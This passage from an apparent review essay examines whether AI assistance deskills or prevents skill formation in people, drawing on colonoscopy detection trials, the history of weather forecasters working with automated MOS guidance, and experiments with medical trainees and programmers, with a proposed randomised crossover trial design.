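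Troya's participants, however, watched recordings. Their gaze narrowed while the software was on, but the experiment did not test whether it stayed narrow afterwards. A Dutch study registered as *The Influence of Artificial Intelligence (AI) Assisted Polyp Detection (Discovery System)* has since used eye-tracking glasses during real colonoscopies on 52 patients, but it also concerns the effect of AI while doctors are using it.

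Another possibility is that people make less effort when they expect help. Du-Crow, Warren and colleagues (2019), in *Is there a safety-net effect with computer-aided detection (CAD)?*, asked 52 people to find clusters of tiny bright specks in artificial images resembling mammograms. When participants knew that a computer would mark suspicious areas after their own first search, they covered less of the image in that search. But they did not miss significantly more of the clusters that the computer failed to mark.

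Budzyń and colleagues cite a later version of this experiment as evidence that physicians detect less when they expect support. The participants in the 2019 version were not experts, and the result concerned how much they searched rather than how much they found. A more basic problem is that the Polish endoscopists could see on non-AI days that no boxes were appearing, so they had no help to expect. Either of these explanations works only if a habit from AI days carries over to the other days. Budzyń and colleagues assume something similar when they suggest that doctors become less motivated, less focused and less responsible without AI, but they did not measure motivation or focus.

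The third explanation is that skills fade when people stop using them. Macnamara, Berber and colleagues (2024) set out this theory in *Does using artificial intelligence assistance accelerate skill decay and hinder skill development*. Skills that need a lot of thought fade faster than those that are mainly physical. A person can also stop using one part of a skill while still doing the job. For example, a radiologist who reads scans with AI every day may no longer practise telling two similar abnormalities apart. Macnamara and colleagues think this loss is hard to notice because her results remain good for as long as the software works.

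Macnamara and colleagues draw their main evidence from pilots. Casner and others studied airline pilots who had learned to fly by hand but had spent most of their careers on autopilot. The pilots were rusty at controlling the aircraft and scanning the instruments, though these skills were largely intact. They did much worse at keeping track of where they were, planning the next steps and dealing with failed instruments. From this, Macnamara and colleagues predict that AI will damage skills more than an autopilot does, because it takes over more of the thinking. They knew of no research at the time on how AI assistants affect their users' skills. *Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026) describes an accounting study that fits the prediction well. The accountants had used an automated system for more than ten years, and when they lost it they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks.

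Disuse is a poor explanation for the Polish result, because the doctors still did nearly half of their colonoscopies unaided and only about three months had passed. Decay should also grow with exposure, yet the Norwegian doctors used the software more, the Japanese doctors used it for longer, and neither group showed a decline. If AI did cause the Polish decline, a change in attention or in how doctors look at the screen is a better explanation, and they could probably reverse that much faster than they could relearn a forgotten skill. Disuse remains a serious concern when a system takes over a whole task for years, but no hospital in these studies used CADe that way.

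### Evidence from other specialties

Outside colonoscopy, there is much more opinion about deskilling than measurement of it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, published in October 2026, searched for direct evidence that clinicians' skills decline after they use AI and found it only in the Polish study. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, a review for the technicians who perform ultrasound scans, found no direct evidence of deskilling among them. The review bases its concern about deskilling on experiments with other kinds of images and on general theory about automation.

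Radiology has used detection software for longer than most specialties, but its experiments mostly test how readers respond to a system's advice on the images in front of them. *The message matters* (Patterson and Kunar, 2024), for instance, starts from the finding that people searching mammograms make more errors when the software fails. That is overreliance, and it should end when the software is off. The mammography studies in which radiologists read scans alone and then with AI a few weeks later come closer to testing deskilling, but they don't include a final unaided reading. *Three Futures for the Diagnostic Radiologist* (2026) leaves open whether deskilling will occur across the whole specialty.

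The experiments with pathologists have the same limit, since they record only whether a pathologist changes her answer after seeing the AI's. *Augmentation or erosion?* also reports no study that measured experienced doctors' unaided reasoning before and after months of working with a language model. This gap is larger than the one in radiology. A polyp detector takes over one perceptual task, while a language model can suggest the diagnosis, the tests and the treatment. Macnamara and colleagues expect the skills needed for this kind of mental work to fade fastest.

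Lenharo reports that 77% of physicians and 70% of nurses in a 2026 survey of US health-care workers feared losing skills through overreliance on AI. These figures give some indication of morale and of how willing staff might be to practise without AI, but they are not evidence that skills have declined. If Macnamara and colleagues are right that people cannot easily notice their own decline, doctors' worry or confidence may be a poor guide to how much skill they have lost.

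### A trial that could settle the question

Budzyń and colleagues call for randomised crossover trials, in which each endoscopist works both with and without AI and chance decides the order. A trial could follow this schedule:

| Months | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | No AI (baseline) | No AI (baseline) |
| 4–9 | AI | No AI |
| 10–12 | No AI (test) | No AI (test) |
| 13–18 | No AI | AI |
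| 19–21 | No AI (test) | No AI (test) |

The main result would be the difference between the two groups' changes from baseline to the first test:

$$(A_{\text{test}} - A_{\text{baseline}}) - (B_{\text{test}} - B_{\text{baseline}}).$$

If group A's ADR fell from 28% to 23% while group B's fell from 28% to 27%, AI's estimated effect would be a loss of four percentage points. Group B's fall would account for the season, the suspended screening programme and anything else that affected both groups. The main result has to come from the first test because a crossover normally assumes that a treatment's effect wears off before the groups swap, and nobody knows whether the effect of AI does. Group A's later months without AI would show how quickly its doctors recovered.

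A third group should use AI on random days, as the Polish doctors did. If only this group got worse, the cause would more likely be switching back and forth than a loss of ability.

The trial would have to be much larger than the existing studies. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two rates $p_1$ and $p_2$, each group needs about

$$n = \frac{7.84\,[\,p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

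test colonoscopies. For 28.4% against 22.4%, this gives about 820. But 100 colonoscopies by one endoscopist tell us less about AI than 100 by different endoscopists, since doctors differ so much. Among the experienced Norwegians, the starting rates ran from 11.6% to 37.3%. If each doctor performs 100 test procedures, and 2% of the variation in results lies between doctors, the requirement grows by a factor of $1 + 99 \times 0.02$, or about three. Each group would then need around 25 endoscopists. To detect a loss of three points instead of six, it would need around 100. Comparing each doctor's change from baseline would add the random error of the baseline to the calculation, so these are minimum figures.

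The benefits of CADe are uncertain, which weakens the objection some doctors may have to withholding it from half of the patients for months. Randomised trials have usually found a higher ADR with CADe, but Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori point out in their reply that many observational studies have not. According to *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer*, a 2026 review, many of the extra adenomas it detects are very small, and no randomised trial has yet shown that CADe reduces the number of people who get colorectal cancer.

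ADR alone would not be enough, because it varies with the patients. In a sample of cases, a second endoscopist could immediately re-examine the colon and count the growths the first one missed, including serrated lesions. The researchers should also record withdrawal times, and at each test they should show every doctor the same videos of known polyps and track her gaze. An endoscopist who did as well as before on the videos but missed more growths in the clinic would have kept her ability but changed her habits, which a reminder or a few days of supervised practice might correct. If she also missed polyps in the videos that she had found in earlier tests, she would have lost some of her skill.

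## What has automation done to the skill of weather forecasters?

Endoscopists have worked with detection software for only a few years, but weather forecasters have had computer guidance since the late 1950s. By the 1970s, some forecasters thought it was making their colleagues worse at the job. The best-known warning came from Leonard Snellman, who headed the scientific services division of the US National Weather Service's Western Region. In *Operational Forecasting Using Automated Guidance* (1977), he warned that a forecaster could now come to work, accept the output of physics-based models and model output statistics (MOS), put it into words and go home without using what he knew about the weather. Snellman called this "meteorological cancer" because the habit was spreading slowly.

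### The warning and its evidence

Snellman listed three danger signs. First, forecasters were becoming communicators who contributed little meteorology. Second, they were losing enthusiasm, and the system encouraged them to follow guidance blindly, since they could expect criticism if they departed from it and were wrong but seldom got praise if they were right. Third, some forecasts seemed to be getting less accurate. The imbalance between criticism and praise could alone discourage useful changes. If a forecaster's changes improve the forecast six times in ten, the public probably benefits, but it is safest for her to change nothing because she is blamed for the four failures and gets little credit for the six successes.

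He objected to a plan, popular with some managers, under which people would write only the first few hours of a forecast and leave the rest to MOS. He did not oppose automation, and he reminded his readers that "wise old forecasters" had been wrong to say computers would never produce a decent forecast.

Snellman's evidence that forecasts were getting worse was thin, as he partly admitted. Forecasters at the national center used computer models to draw maps of surface pressure 30 hours ahead. The maps improved rapidly after 1958 but stopped improving after 1969. One explanation was that forecasters had become so impressed by the models that they contributed less. Snellman's other explanation was that the models had not improved much since a new one arrived in 1966, and that after three years people had added as much to it as they could. He thought both were probably partly right. The map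 scores can't show how much each contributed, because they measure only the combined performance of forecaster and model.

In Chicago, the share of correct forecasts fell slightly for six years and then rose for two after 1951. Snellman suspected that the guidance was the cause, but said he would need more information to be confident.

### The MAN/MOS programme

By then the Western Region had been trying to fix the problem for more than a year, as *The MAN/MOS Program* (MacDonald, 1977) describes. MOS forecasts of the chance of rain had improved so much that in the winter of 1974–75 the region's offices barely beat them, even though every forecaster had the MOS figure available.

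The region's scientists first examined how forecasters were using that figure by rescoring the winter's forecasts as though none could differ from MOS by more than a set amount. For example, if MOS gave an 80% chance of rain and the office gave 20%, a limit of 50 points changed the office's forecast to 30%. The offices would have scored best with a limit of about 20 points, and the best limit was smaller for later periods. Their forecasters had mostly moved the figure in the right direction but too far.

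This does not fit Snellman's diagnosis well, because a forecaster who copies MOS cannot stray too far from it. Both habits may have existed, but the rescoring cannot show how many forecasters were copying, because it leaves a copied forecast unchanged. The fault MacDonald could measure was that forecasters paid the guidance too little attention.

From 1 December 1975, the region's nine offices competed against MOS and each other. Every week, headquarters ranked the offices by how much each had improved on MOS at its two locations, and sent each office the ranking and a list of its errors beside those of MOS. Headquarters advised forecasters to start from the MOS figure and make large changes only for very good reasons. It also taught them when MOS was likely to fail, such as when the underlying model had started from a wrong picture of the atmosphere.

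The ranking used the Brier score, the average squared error of probability forecasts. An 80% forecast of rain scores 0.04 if it rains and 0.64 if it stays dry, so lower is better. An office's improvement on MOS was its skill score, the fraction by which its Brier score was lower than that of MOS.

Over the first winter, with 12,833 forecasts, the offices scored 0.098, about 12% better than the MOS score of 0.111. Every office beat MOS in every period, by an average of 18.7% for the first 12 hours and 7.3% for the period from 24 to 36 hours ahead. MacDonald compared both with climatology, a forecast based only on how often it usually rains. In one year the offices went from slightly over 25% better than climatology to nearly 34% better, while MOS stayed near 25%. When he repeated the rescoring, moving the new forecasts closer to MOS made them worse overall, so the forecasters' large departures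 from MOS were now mostly improvements.

MacDonald had no comparison region without the programme that winter, so he could not rule out that forecasters elsewhere had improved too. MOS provides a partial check, because an easy winter should have improved its score as well. The Polish colonoscopy study had no such check on whether one season's patients were harder cases than another's. But MacDonald's earlier figures came from a somewhat different set of places. The programme also combined competition, feedback, training and a new way of starting a forecast, so nobody can tell which of these worked. San Francisco, which had the largest improvement at 22.6%, also had satellite film loops constantly available, and Snellman gave the loops some of the credit.

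The novelty of the contest may also have contributed to the gain. In an interim table for October 1976 to January 1977, the offices' lead over MOS was 8.4%. The first winter's figure covers a partly different set of months, so the drop may mean little.

The speed of the improvement is the best evidence about skill. Four months is too short a time to relearn meteorology, so most of the forecasters must still have had the ability to beat MOS but lacked a reason or a method for using it. They had not had long to lose it, though, because the first MOS rain forecasts for the whole country dated only from January 1972. Those forecasts replaced a product that forecasters at the national center had made by judgement, according to Dallavalle (2020) in *Post-Processing Weather Prediction Model Output in the United States National Weather Service*.

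### Low cloud at the airport

From March to December 1976, seven of the offices also compared their forecasts for 16 airports with MOS. Pilots need to know the ceiling, which is the height of the cloud base, and the visibility. The forecasts put each into one of five categories.

| | Forecasters | MOS |
|---|---|---|
| Ceilings below 1,000 feet put in the right category | 28% | 11% |
| Visibilities below 3 miles put in the right category | about a third | 13% |
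| Ceilings of 100 feet or lower forecast as 2,000 feet or higher | 46 of 254 | 155 of 254 |
| All ceilings put in the right category | 89.57% | 89.58% |
| Official score for ceilings | 67.3 | 66.6 |

The forecasters predicted ceilings below 1,000 feet two and a half times as often as MOS did, and about 32% of their predictions named the right category, the same share as for MOS. Their extra successes therefore did not come merely from predicting low cloud at every opportunity.

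Yet the official scoring rated the offices and MOS about equal. The ceiling was at 2,000 feet or higher about 90% of the time, and a forecaster who predicted that every day would have been right more often than either. Snellman and MacDonald both thought the score didn't reflect the differences that mattered. A manager who trusted it could have handed airport forecasts to MOS, believing that forecasters added nothing, and pilots would have lost much of their warning of low cloud. The score would also have been a poor way to detect deskilling, since forecasters could have lost most of their advantage in predicting low cloud with hardly any change in their score.

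### Disuse and new duties

In *Whither the Weather Analysis and Forecasting Process?* (2003), the American meteorologist Lance Bosart argued that people would keep an advantage over steadily improving guidance only if someone found ways to stop their skills deteriorating through disuse. He was most concerned about forecasters who relied on MOS and the models day after day instead of thinking for themselves, and then had to forecast unusual weather.

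The quick recovery of 1975–76 does not refute him, because by 2003 a forecaster could have spent an entire career with MOS, and a skill can survive four years of light use but not thirty. However, Maglaras (2004), in *Improving Temperature Verification Results Within the IFPS/GFE Framework*, reports a later case of rapid improvement. The Albany office's temperature forecasts improved dramatically relative to MOS over a very short period from September 2002, which he credits to deliberate changes in how the forecasters worked. This is one office's account of its own success, but it suggests that a weak score against MOS can come from poor working methods as well as lost ability.

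Forecasters can also lose practice because other work takes up their time. Stuart and colleagues, reporting on a January 2004 forum in Seattle, described how National Weather Service forecasters had stopped writing forecasts as text and instead filled in a digital grid of weather values, which software turned into text and maps. Forecasters said that producing these could take up more of the job than working out what the atmosphere was doing. A forecaster might therefore gain years of experience with the software but very little in diagnosing the weather. Stuart and colleagues wanted separate training in the two skills throughout a forecaster's career, because diagnostic experience is what adds most to the guidance when dangerous weather is close.

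The forum proposed that forecasters act like airline pilots, stepping in only at critical moments, but Snellman had already raised an objection to this approach. He asked whether a forecaster who simply accepts guidance until a critical situation arises can be expected to perform well, and compared this to asking an athlete to win important games without ever practising. He also quoted a letter from J. S. Sawyer, a retired British meteorologist, who regretted that forecasters no longer met every day to discuss the weather maps. Sawyer wondered whether newer forecasters, although they still learned the theory, gained the same insight into how the atmosphere works.

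The participants in Seattle were less troubled than Snellman by the idea of forecasters becoming communicators, a change they thought probable. Stuart and colleagues suggested that explaining forecasts well might help the public more than the modest gains in accuracy still to come. That is a reasonable use of forecasters' time if the guidance is good, but forecasters who cannot judge the guidance will pass on its errors to the public.

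### How much decline did anyone measure?

Very little of the decline Snellman feared was ever measured. His evidence was maps that stopped improving, a slight dip in Chicago and another in the Western Region in 1974–75. The following winter, the region issued its best rain forecasts up to then. Over the next decades, forecasts of almost every kind improved greatly. Forecasters at the national center continued to outperform individual weather models, though not the best statistical blend of them.

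The forecasters' lead over the guidance did shrink on many routine forecasts, and people easily mistake this for a loss of skill. Suppose that over ten years the Brier score of MOS improves from 0.120 to 0.100, and the forecasters' score improves from 0.100 to 0.095. Their lead falls from 17% to 5%, even though their forecasts have improved. Brooks's calculation of how few temperature forecasts a person could usefully improve is also based on the quality of MOS, and does not assume that forecasters had become worse.

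But better forecasts do not prove that forecasters kept their skills, either. If the models supplied all of the improvement, forecasters' unaided ability could have fallen a long way without any visible effect. To find out, a forecast office would have had to ask its staff to write some forecasts from observations and charts before seeing any guidance, and to repeat this every few years on days of similar difficulty. Snellman, MacDonald, and Stuart and colleagues report no such test. Their scores were for forecasts made with guidance, and they had only opinions about how well forecasters could have done without it.

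Even so, the evidence counts against the strongest form of the warning, in which most forecasters become mere copyists. MacDonald found that forecasters made large, successful departures from MOS in 1975–76, and people are still ahead of the models on some difficult problems, such as predicting the rapid intensification of hurricanes. Some forecasters may nonetheless have lost skills they rarely needed.

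### How forecasters judge learned models

Learned weather models make the question more pressing because they are often more accurate than older guidance and give forecasters less to inspect. The most detailed studies of how US forecasters judge AI guidance predate the regular use of learned models of the whole atmosphere. For *Exploring NWS Forecasters' Assessment of AI Guidance Trustworthiness*, Cains, Wirz and colleagues (2024) interviewed 16 National Weather Service forecasters in 2021 and 2022. Each forecaster looked at one of two experimental products, one for predicting severe hail and the other for predicting thunderstorm type, and rated from 0 to 10 how much to trust it.

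The first ratings ranged from 2 to 8, and three forecasters declined to give one because they knew too little. Forecasters then read about the product's training, its developers and its past results. Fourteen of the 16 trusted it more after seeing how well its predictions had matched the weather, and the other two's trust did not change. The forecasters disagreed about how much they needed to know about how it worked. One said they would adopt a model right away if it performed well, without knowing what was in it. Another distrusted black boxes and wanted to understand a model and see it in action. Many said they came to trust a model over time by using it on their own local weather.

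These habits are sensible and close to what computational reliabilism would recommend. But Cains and colleagues measured trust, not whether it was deserved. No forecaster saw a product with a bad record, so the interviews do not show how readily forecasters would stop trusting one, or whether they would notice a particular wrong prediction.

A companion study, *National Weather Service (NWS) Forecasters' Perceptions of AI/ML* (Wirz, Demuth and colleagues, 2024), combined these interviews with 13 more about coastal fog. None of the 29 forecasters opposed the use of AI, though opponents may have been less willing to take part. Several feared that colleagues would rely on AI models in weather unlike anything in the training data, or that the models would miss extreme events. Some mistakenly thought that the models kept learning from every forecast or were free of human bias, beliefs that could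 encourage overreliance. One admitted that they would probably assume a product was better if they heard it used machine learning.

Forecasters can also underrate a learned model. In *Understanding and Evaluating Trust in AI Forecasts*, McGovern describes a spring 2024 experiment in which forecasters and researchers compared week-ahead predictions from three learned models with those of the physics-based GFS. The participants rated the GFS best on 11 of 20 days and GraphCast, the most popular learned model, best on four. Objective scores favoured the GFS less often. McGovern says the participants probably liked its more realistic detail. Models trained to minimise average squared error tend to produce smooth maps, which can look wrong to an experienced forecaster yet be more accurate. Recognising a realistic map is part of a forecaster's skill with older models, but it may have misled some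 forecasters here.

A more recent study, *Forecaster perspectives on model quality and verification at the Norwegian Meteorological Institute* (Remes, Køltzow and colleagues, 2026), reports on workshops with 50 duty forecasters in Tromsø, Bergen and Oslo between April 2024 and June 2025. The forecasters said they learned how good a model was mainly from their own shifts, and then from talking to colleagues. They also wrote comments on how well the models predicted various kinds of weather. They were confident in their judgement of the guidance in 81% of the comments, and judged it poor in 60%. Several of their opinions matched known weaknesses of the models, such as predicting temperatures that are too high on the coldest winter nights.

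In Bergen and Oslo, the forecasters also discussed what they would need before they trusted learned models as much as physics-based ones. They wanted:

- scores at least as good as those of the existing models, above all for the weather that matters most to their decisions;
- case studies of rare and extreme weather;
- at least six to twelve months of running the old and new models side by side;
- clear information about the training data, and forecasts that make physical sense.

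A year of parallel running would cover all the seasons but few of the rarest storms, so the evaluation would have to rely heavily on the case studies. The workshop evidence is also limited because the workshop leaders had developed or tested the institute's models, which may have influenced what forecasters said. The notes stuck on a board record what forecasters believe about their judgement but don't measure how good it is.

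Some forecasters asked for a tool that would automatically score their forecasts and send them the results. The Western Region was posting such results to its offices every week in 1975. Remes and colleagues also report that the institute mostly checked its orange and red weather warnings and seldom checked the milder yellow ones. So forecasters can go without feedback on their own decisions because nobody has organised it, even though outcomes are known within days.

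### Who does what now

The managers Snellman opposed wanted to divide the work between people and machines by time, with people handling the first few hours. Weather services now divide it more by task. Computers produce nearly all the routine numbers. Forecasters decide which guidance to believe when the models disagree, adjust it for local conditions, and explain the risks to emergency managers and the public. In the US, only forecasters have the authority to issue official watches and warnings, and in Norway, duty forecasters issue the warnings too.

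Weather services are adopting learned models at different speeds. The US National Hurricane Center already uses them daily. In Britain, they were not yet a routine part of the national forecast in summer 2026, according to the Met Office's *Confidence gap presents a potential challenge for AI weather forecasts*. The Met Office runs any upgrade alongside the existing system before it goes live, and it expects future forecasts to combine learned and physics-based models. Its meteorologists will continue to fine-tune the details, and some staff are taking data science courses.

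The public may be slower than forecasters to accept AI forecasts. In a Met Office survey, around 80% of people said they would be confident making decisions from physics-based forecasts, compared with around 40% for AI forecasts. Few had knowingly used an AI forecast, so most were judging something unfamiliar.

Many of the forecasters Wirz and colleagues interviewed expected to spend more of their time talking to the people who use forecasts. Some looked forward to it, and one imagined forecasters becoming "translators of science". This shift matches Snellman's first danger sign. Whether it is a danger depends on how much practice these forecasters still get at judging the weather for themselves, which none of the studies measured.

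### What carries over to medicine

As medical software improves, hospitals should expect its accuracy to approach or pass that of the doctors who use it. As in forecasting, this would not be evidence that the doctors had lost skill. Only testing doctors without the software could show that, and forecast offices apparently never systematically tested their forecasters this way.

Doctors have the same reason as Snellman's forecasters to follow a system too readily, and the experiments with mock jurors suggest that doctors could face a heavier penalty than forecasters for wrongly ignoring it.

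The MAN/MOS programme offers a partial remedy where results arrive quickly. An endoscopist could record whether she thinks a growth is an adenoma, alongside the software's answer, and compare both with the laboratory result days or weeks later. She would then learn how often she was right to disagree with the software. The method would be far too slow for cancer screening. The Western Region collected nearly 13,000 scored forecasts in four months, whereas a radiologist who reads 5,000 mammograms a year, with about six cancers per 1,000 women, will see only about 30 cancers a year, so a weekly ranking of radiologists by cancers found would mostly reflect chance.

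Even if forecasters kept their skills under automation, doctors may not, because most of them have fewer chances to discover errors. A forecaster who copied MOS still saw the next day's weather, so she could regularly notice when the guidance was wrong and ask why. A radiologist who accepts a wrong "all clear" may never hear of it.

Many of the forecasters who recovered in 1975–76 also had the advantage of having learned the job before MOS existed, so they were returning to skills they already had. Doctors who train with AI from the beginning might have no such skills to return to.

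## Do trainees who learn with AI acquire the skill at all?

The main worry about trainees is never-skilling. The commentary *AI In Dental Education* uses the term only for graduates who lack the knowledge and independent reasoning expected of a clinician, not for students who merely write poor prompts or distrust AI. Greengrass (2026), in *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support*, also describes "mis-skilling", in which a trainee learns an AI system's mistakes and repeats them in later cases.

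### Why never-skilling is easy to miss

A trainee has no earlier results to compare with and no old ability to recover, and good results with the tool can hide the problem. Suppose that software finds 85% of polyps and that a trainee working alone finds a share $u$. If the trainee and the software miss polyps independently of each other, together they find

$$1-(1-u)(1-0.85).$$

A trainee who finds 60% of polyps alone finds 94% with the software, and one who finds only 20% alone finds 88%. A supervisor who looked only at results with the software on would think both trainees were good, although the second misses four in five polyps without it. The information scientist Kevin Crowston told Lenharo that people can perform well by "borrowing skills from the AI" without developing those skills.

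A study of never-skilling therefore has to compare trainees who learned with AI to trainees who learned without it, and test both groups without the tool. Researchers should assign trainees to the groups at random, because weaker or keener trainees might otherwise choose AI. The test should also come weeks or months after the training. Greengrass notes that conditions that make learning harder can help people remember what they learned and apply it elsewhere, so a test on the same day may miss part of the benefit of working without AI.

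### Endoscopists in training

*Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Colonoscopy Improves Adenoma Detection by Trainee and Less-Experienced Endoscopists* pools randomised trials that compared colonoscopies with and without CADe. Detecting more adenomas with the software on is good for patients, but the paper does not show how well the trainees could detect them later without it.

The Norwegian trial by Pedersen and colleagues did measure this. Besides the experienced doctors, it included seven who had done between 100 and 1,000 colonoscopies. These seven found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more in 31.9% of examinations before using CADe, 39.5% while using it and 36.3% afterwards. After adjustment for differences between patients and doctors, their odds of finding one were almost the same after using CADe as before (odds ratio 1.03, 95% confidence interval 0.79 to 1.34).

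The rise from 31.9% to 36.3% mostly reflects who did the examinations. Of the seven doctors, the three who started with the lowest rates performed only 56 colonoscopies between them in the last phase. The other four doctors' rate rose only from 37.5% to 38.8%.

The software helped these doctors while it was on and had no clear effect afterwards. The first and last phases were about 17 months apart on average, and the doctors might have improved over that time without the software, as might the weak detectors in the Japanese study. But Pedersen and colleagues cite a study in which trainees' detection stopped improving after their first 300 colonoscopies, so these doctors may have had little left to gain. The trial had no group that continued without CADe, so it can't distinguish between these possibilities.

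A more encouraging study from Kraków, *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025), followed three endoscopists who had trained with CADe and three who had trained without it. Training required at least 500 supervised colonoscopies. The researchers then examined the first 1,000 colonoscopies each doctor did afterwards without AI.

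| Unaided results after training | Trained with CADe | Trained without CADe |
|---|---|---|
| ADR | 35.5% | 30.3% |
| Patients with a sessile lesion found | 12.5% | 7.1% |
| Patients with an advanced adenoma found | 5.1% | 4.6% |
| Median withdrawal time | 9 minutes | 8 minutes |

Orzeszko and colleagues suggest that frequent alerts, including false ones, taught the trainees to examine the colon more thoroughly. The longer withdrawal time fits this explanation, although 38% of withdrawal times were missing.

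The numbers look firmer than they are. The 95% confidence interval for the gap in ADR, from 2.9 to 7.6 points, treats the 6,000 patients as independent, but the study really compares three doctors with three others. Orzeszko and colleagues cite earlier research in which trainees' ADR ranged from 14% to 36%. If the standard deviation between doctors is five points, the standard error of the difference between two groups of three is

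$$5 \times \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{3}+\tfrac{1}{3}} \approx 4.1 \text{ points},$$

so a gap of 5.3 points could easily arise by chance. Nobody assigned the trainees at random, and the researchers had no record of their detection rates during training. The study is good evidence that some people can learn to find polyps while using CADe, and weak evidence that CADe teaches them better than conventional training does.

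### Radiology residents and medical students

In *AI-Assisted X-ray Fracture Detection in Residency Training*, residents detected 77% of fractures with AI and 58% without it. *Artificial Intelligence in Medical Education*, a review, describes a study in which trainees reached the correct diagnosis from brain scans in 55% of cases with AI and 30% without it. These benefits are large, but they reflect help the trainees received during the task.

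Other studies tested people after AI-supported teaching, with mostly good results. *Artificial intelligence in radiology education* reports a randomised study of 12 residents learning to rate breast ultrasound images. After training, those who learned with computer-aided diagnosis scored 52 on average, compared with 54 for those taught in person by an expert and 38 for those who studied alone. The groups were so small that one or two strong residents could have accounted for much of the difference, and studying alone is an easy alternative to improve on.

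The results for medical students are mixed. *Artificial Intelligence in Medical Education* describes one trial in which training with AI improved students' recognition of hip fractures, particularly among those who started with low scores. In another, students who used AI to learn to read chest X-rays did no better than the comparison group. The hip-fracture students practised on 100 cases and the chest X-ray students on only 15. The chest software was also less accurate, because it had to detect many kinds of abnormality.

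A larger experiment tested AI separately as a teaching aid and as a diagnostic tool. In *Tool and Tutor?*, He, Li and colleagues (2025) recruited 336 second-year medical students in China who had little or no skill in diagnosing lung cancer from scans. After a lecture, the students watched a 25-minute recorded lesson on real cases. For half the students, the lesson included an AI system's outlines, measurements and estimated chances of cancer, which the lecturer explained. Working either alone or with the AI, each student then judged 30 scans, 15 of which showed cancer.

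| AI in the lesson | AI in the test | Scans judged correctly | Cancers recognised | Benign cases recognised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 68% | 79% | 57% |
| Yes | No | 71% | 75% | 67% |
| No | Yes | 75% | 71% | 80% |
| Yes | Yes | 81% | 83% | 79% |

The second row is the relevant one for never-skilling. Students who had the AI lesson and then worked alone judged about one more scan in 30 correctly. They were less inclined to see cancer, so they raised fewer false alarms but missed more real cancers. He and colleagues rightly treat the missed cancers as arguably more important to patients than overall accuracy.

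The AI lesson also did not make students better at catching the system's errors. Students who had AI in the test accepted its wrong answers about a third of the time after either kind of lesson. A short lesson in which a lecturer explains an AI system's markings is also very different from years of hospital work in which the system answers first. No trial seems to have tested never-skilling directly by having residents work with or without AI for months and then take the same test unaided.

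### Software engineers learning a new library

The closest experiments come from outside medicine. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) gave 52 programmers up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, a library of ready-made code none of them had used. Half of the programmers, chosen at random, could also use an AI assistant, built on GPT-4o, that could write the complete solution. All 52 then took a quiz on Trio without AI.

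Anthropic, the AI company behind the study, reports average scores of 50% for the AI group and 67% for the others. The gap may be slightly smaller, since the paper gives a difference of 4.15 points out of 27, or about 15 percentage points. The gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code. Shen and Tamkin attribute this to the practice that programmers without AI got from running into more errors and having to fix them. The AI group did not finish significantly faster, partly because some members spent a long time writing questions to the assistant.

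This study comes close to the trial needed to test for never-skilling, because it assigned participants at random, used a skill that was new to all of them and tested them without AI. But the test came straight after the tasks, and most participants had programmed for at least seven years, so they were more like surgeons learning to use a new instrument than first-year residents.

Faulty code often fails at once, so a programmer without AI learns from her mistakes. A resident who overlooks a tumour gets no such immediate feedback, so she may learn less from working without AI than these programmers did, unless a supervisor reviews her readings.

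The loss could also be larger with current tools. Shen and Tamkin expect people to learn even less from AI agents that do the work without carefully written questions, because writing those questions made some participants think about the task.

### Giving up sooner

Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, recruited 1,222 people online for three experiments. Participants worked on a series of fraction or reading problems, and some, chosen at random, had GPT-5 in a sidebar. The researchers then removed it without warning and gave everyone three more problems to solve alone. Participants could skip any problem, and their pay did not depend on their answers.

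| Experiment | Solved alone, after AI | Solved alone, no AI before | Skipped, after AI | Skipped, no AI before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Fractions | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| 2. Fractions | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| 3. Reading | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first experiment exaggerates the effect. Liu and colleagues excluded people who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but those with AI could pass this check by copying its answers. The analysis kept 185 of 191 people in the AI group and only 120 of 163 in the group without AI, so the latter lost more of its weakest members. In the second experiment, the researchers first screened everyone with an unaided test. The gap in problems solved fell from 17 points to six, and the difference in skipping was no longer statistically significant. In the reading experiment, both differences were clear.

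After 10 to 15 minutes with AI, these participants did somewhat worse alone and in some cases gave up more readily. They already knew how to do simple fractions, so the experiments do not show people failing to acquire a skill. Liu and colleagues do not know whether the effect lasts an hour or builds up over months. A resident with a sick patient has far stronger reasons to persist than someone earning a few dollars online. The result matters for medicine mainly because trainees learn a great deal from difficult cases, which are also the cases where they are most tempted to ask AI for the answer.

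### Answers, explanations and effort

In both sets of experiments, people who used AI to understand the task did better afterwards than people who used it to get the answer. Shen and Tamkin watched screen recordings and sorted the AI users into six groups:

| How they used the assistant | People | Quiz score | Minutes taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Took its code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 86% | 24 |
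| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 68% | 24 |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 65% | 22 |
| Left all the coding to it | 4 | 39% | 19.5 |
| Began with questions, then left the coding to it | 4 | 35% | 22 |
| Had it repeatedly check or fix their code | 4 | 24% | 31 |

The 12 people in the first three groups averaged about 69%, roughly the same as those who had no AI. In Liu's second experiment, people who said they had mainly asked for answers later solved 65% of the problems alone, while those who had asked for hints or clarification solved 76%.

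However, participants chose how to use the AI, and people who like to understand things may learn more whatever tool they have. In Liu's data, participants who had access to AI but said they never used it solved 89% of the final problems, compared with 77% in the group without access. Access to a tool they didn't use can't have taught them fractions, so they were probably more able or more motivated from the start. The unaided test at the beginning didn't show this difference, but it had only three easy problems.

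Liu and colleagues summarise stronger evidence from a 2025 trial by Bastani and others, which varied the design of the AI. High-school students who practised mathematics with GPT-4 later did worse without it, but a version designed to guide students through the work partly prevented this harm. This supports giving explanations and practice instead of answers, though because the protection was only partial, even a well-designed tutor may still impair learning.

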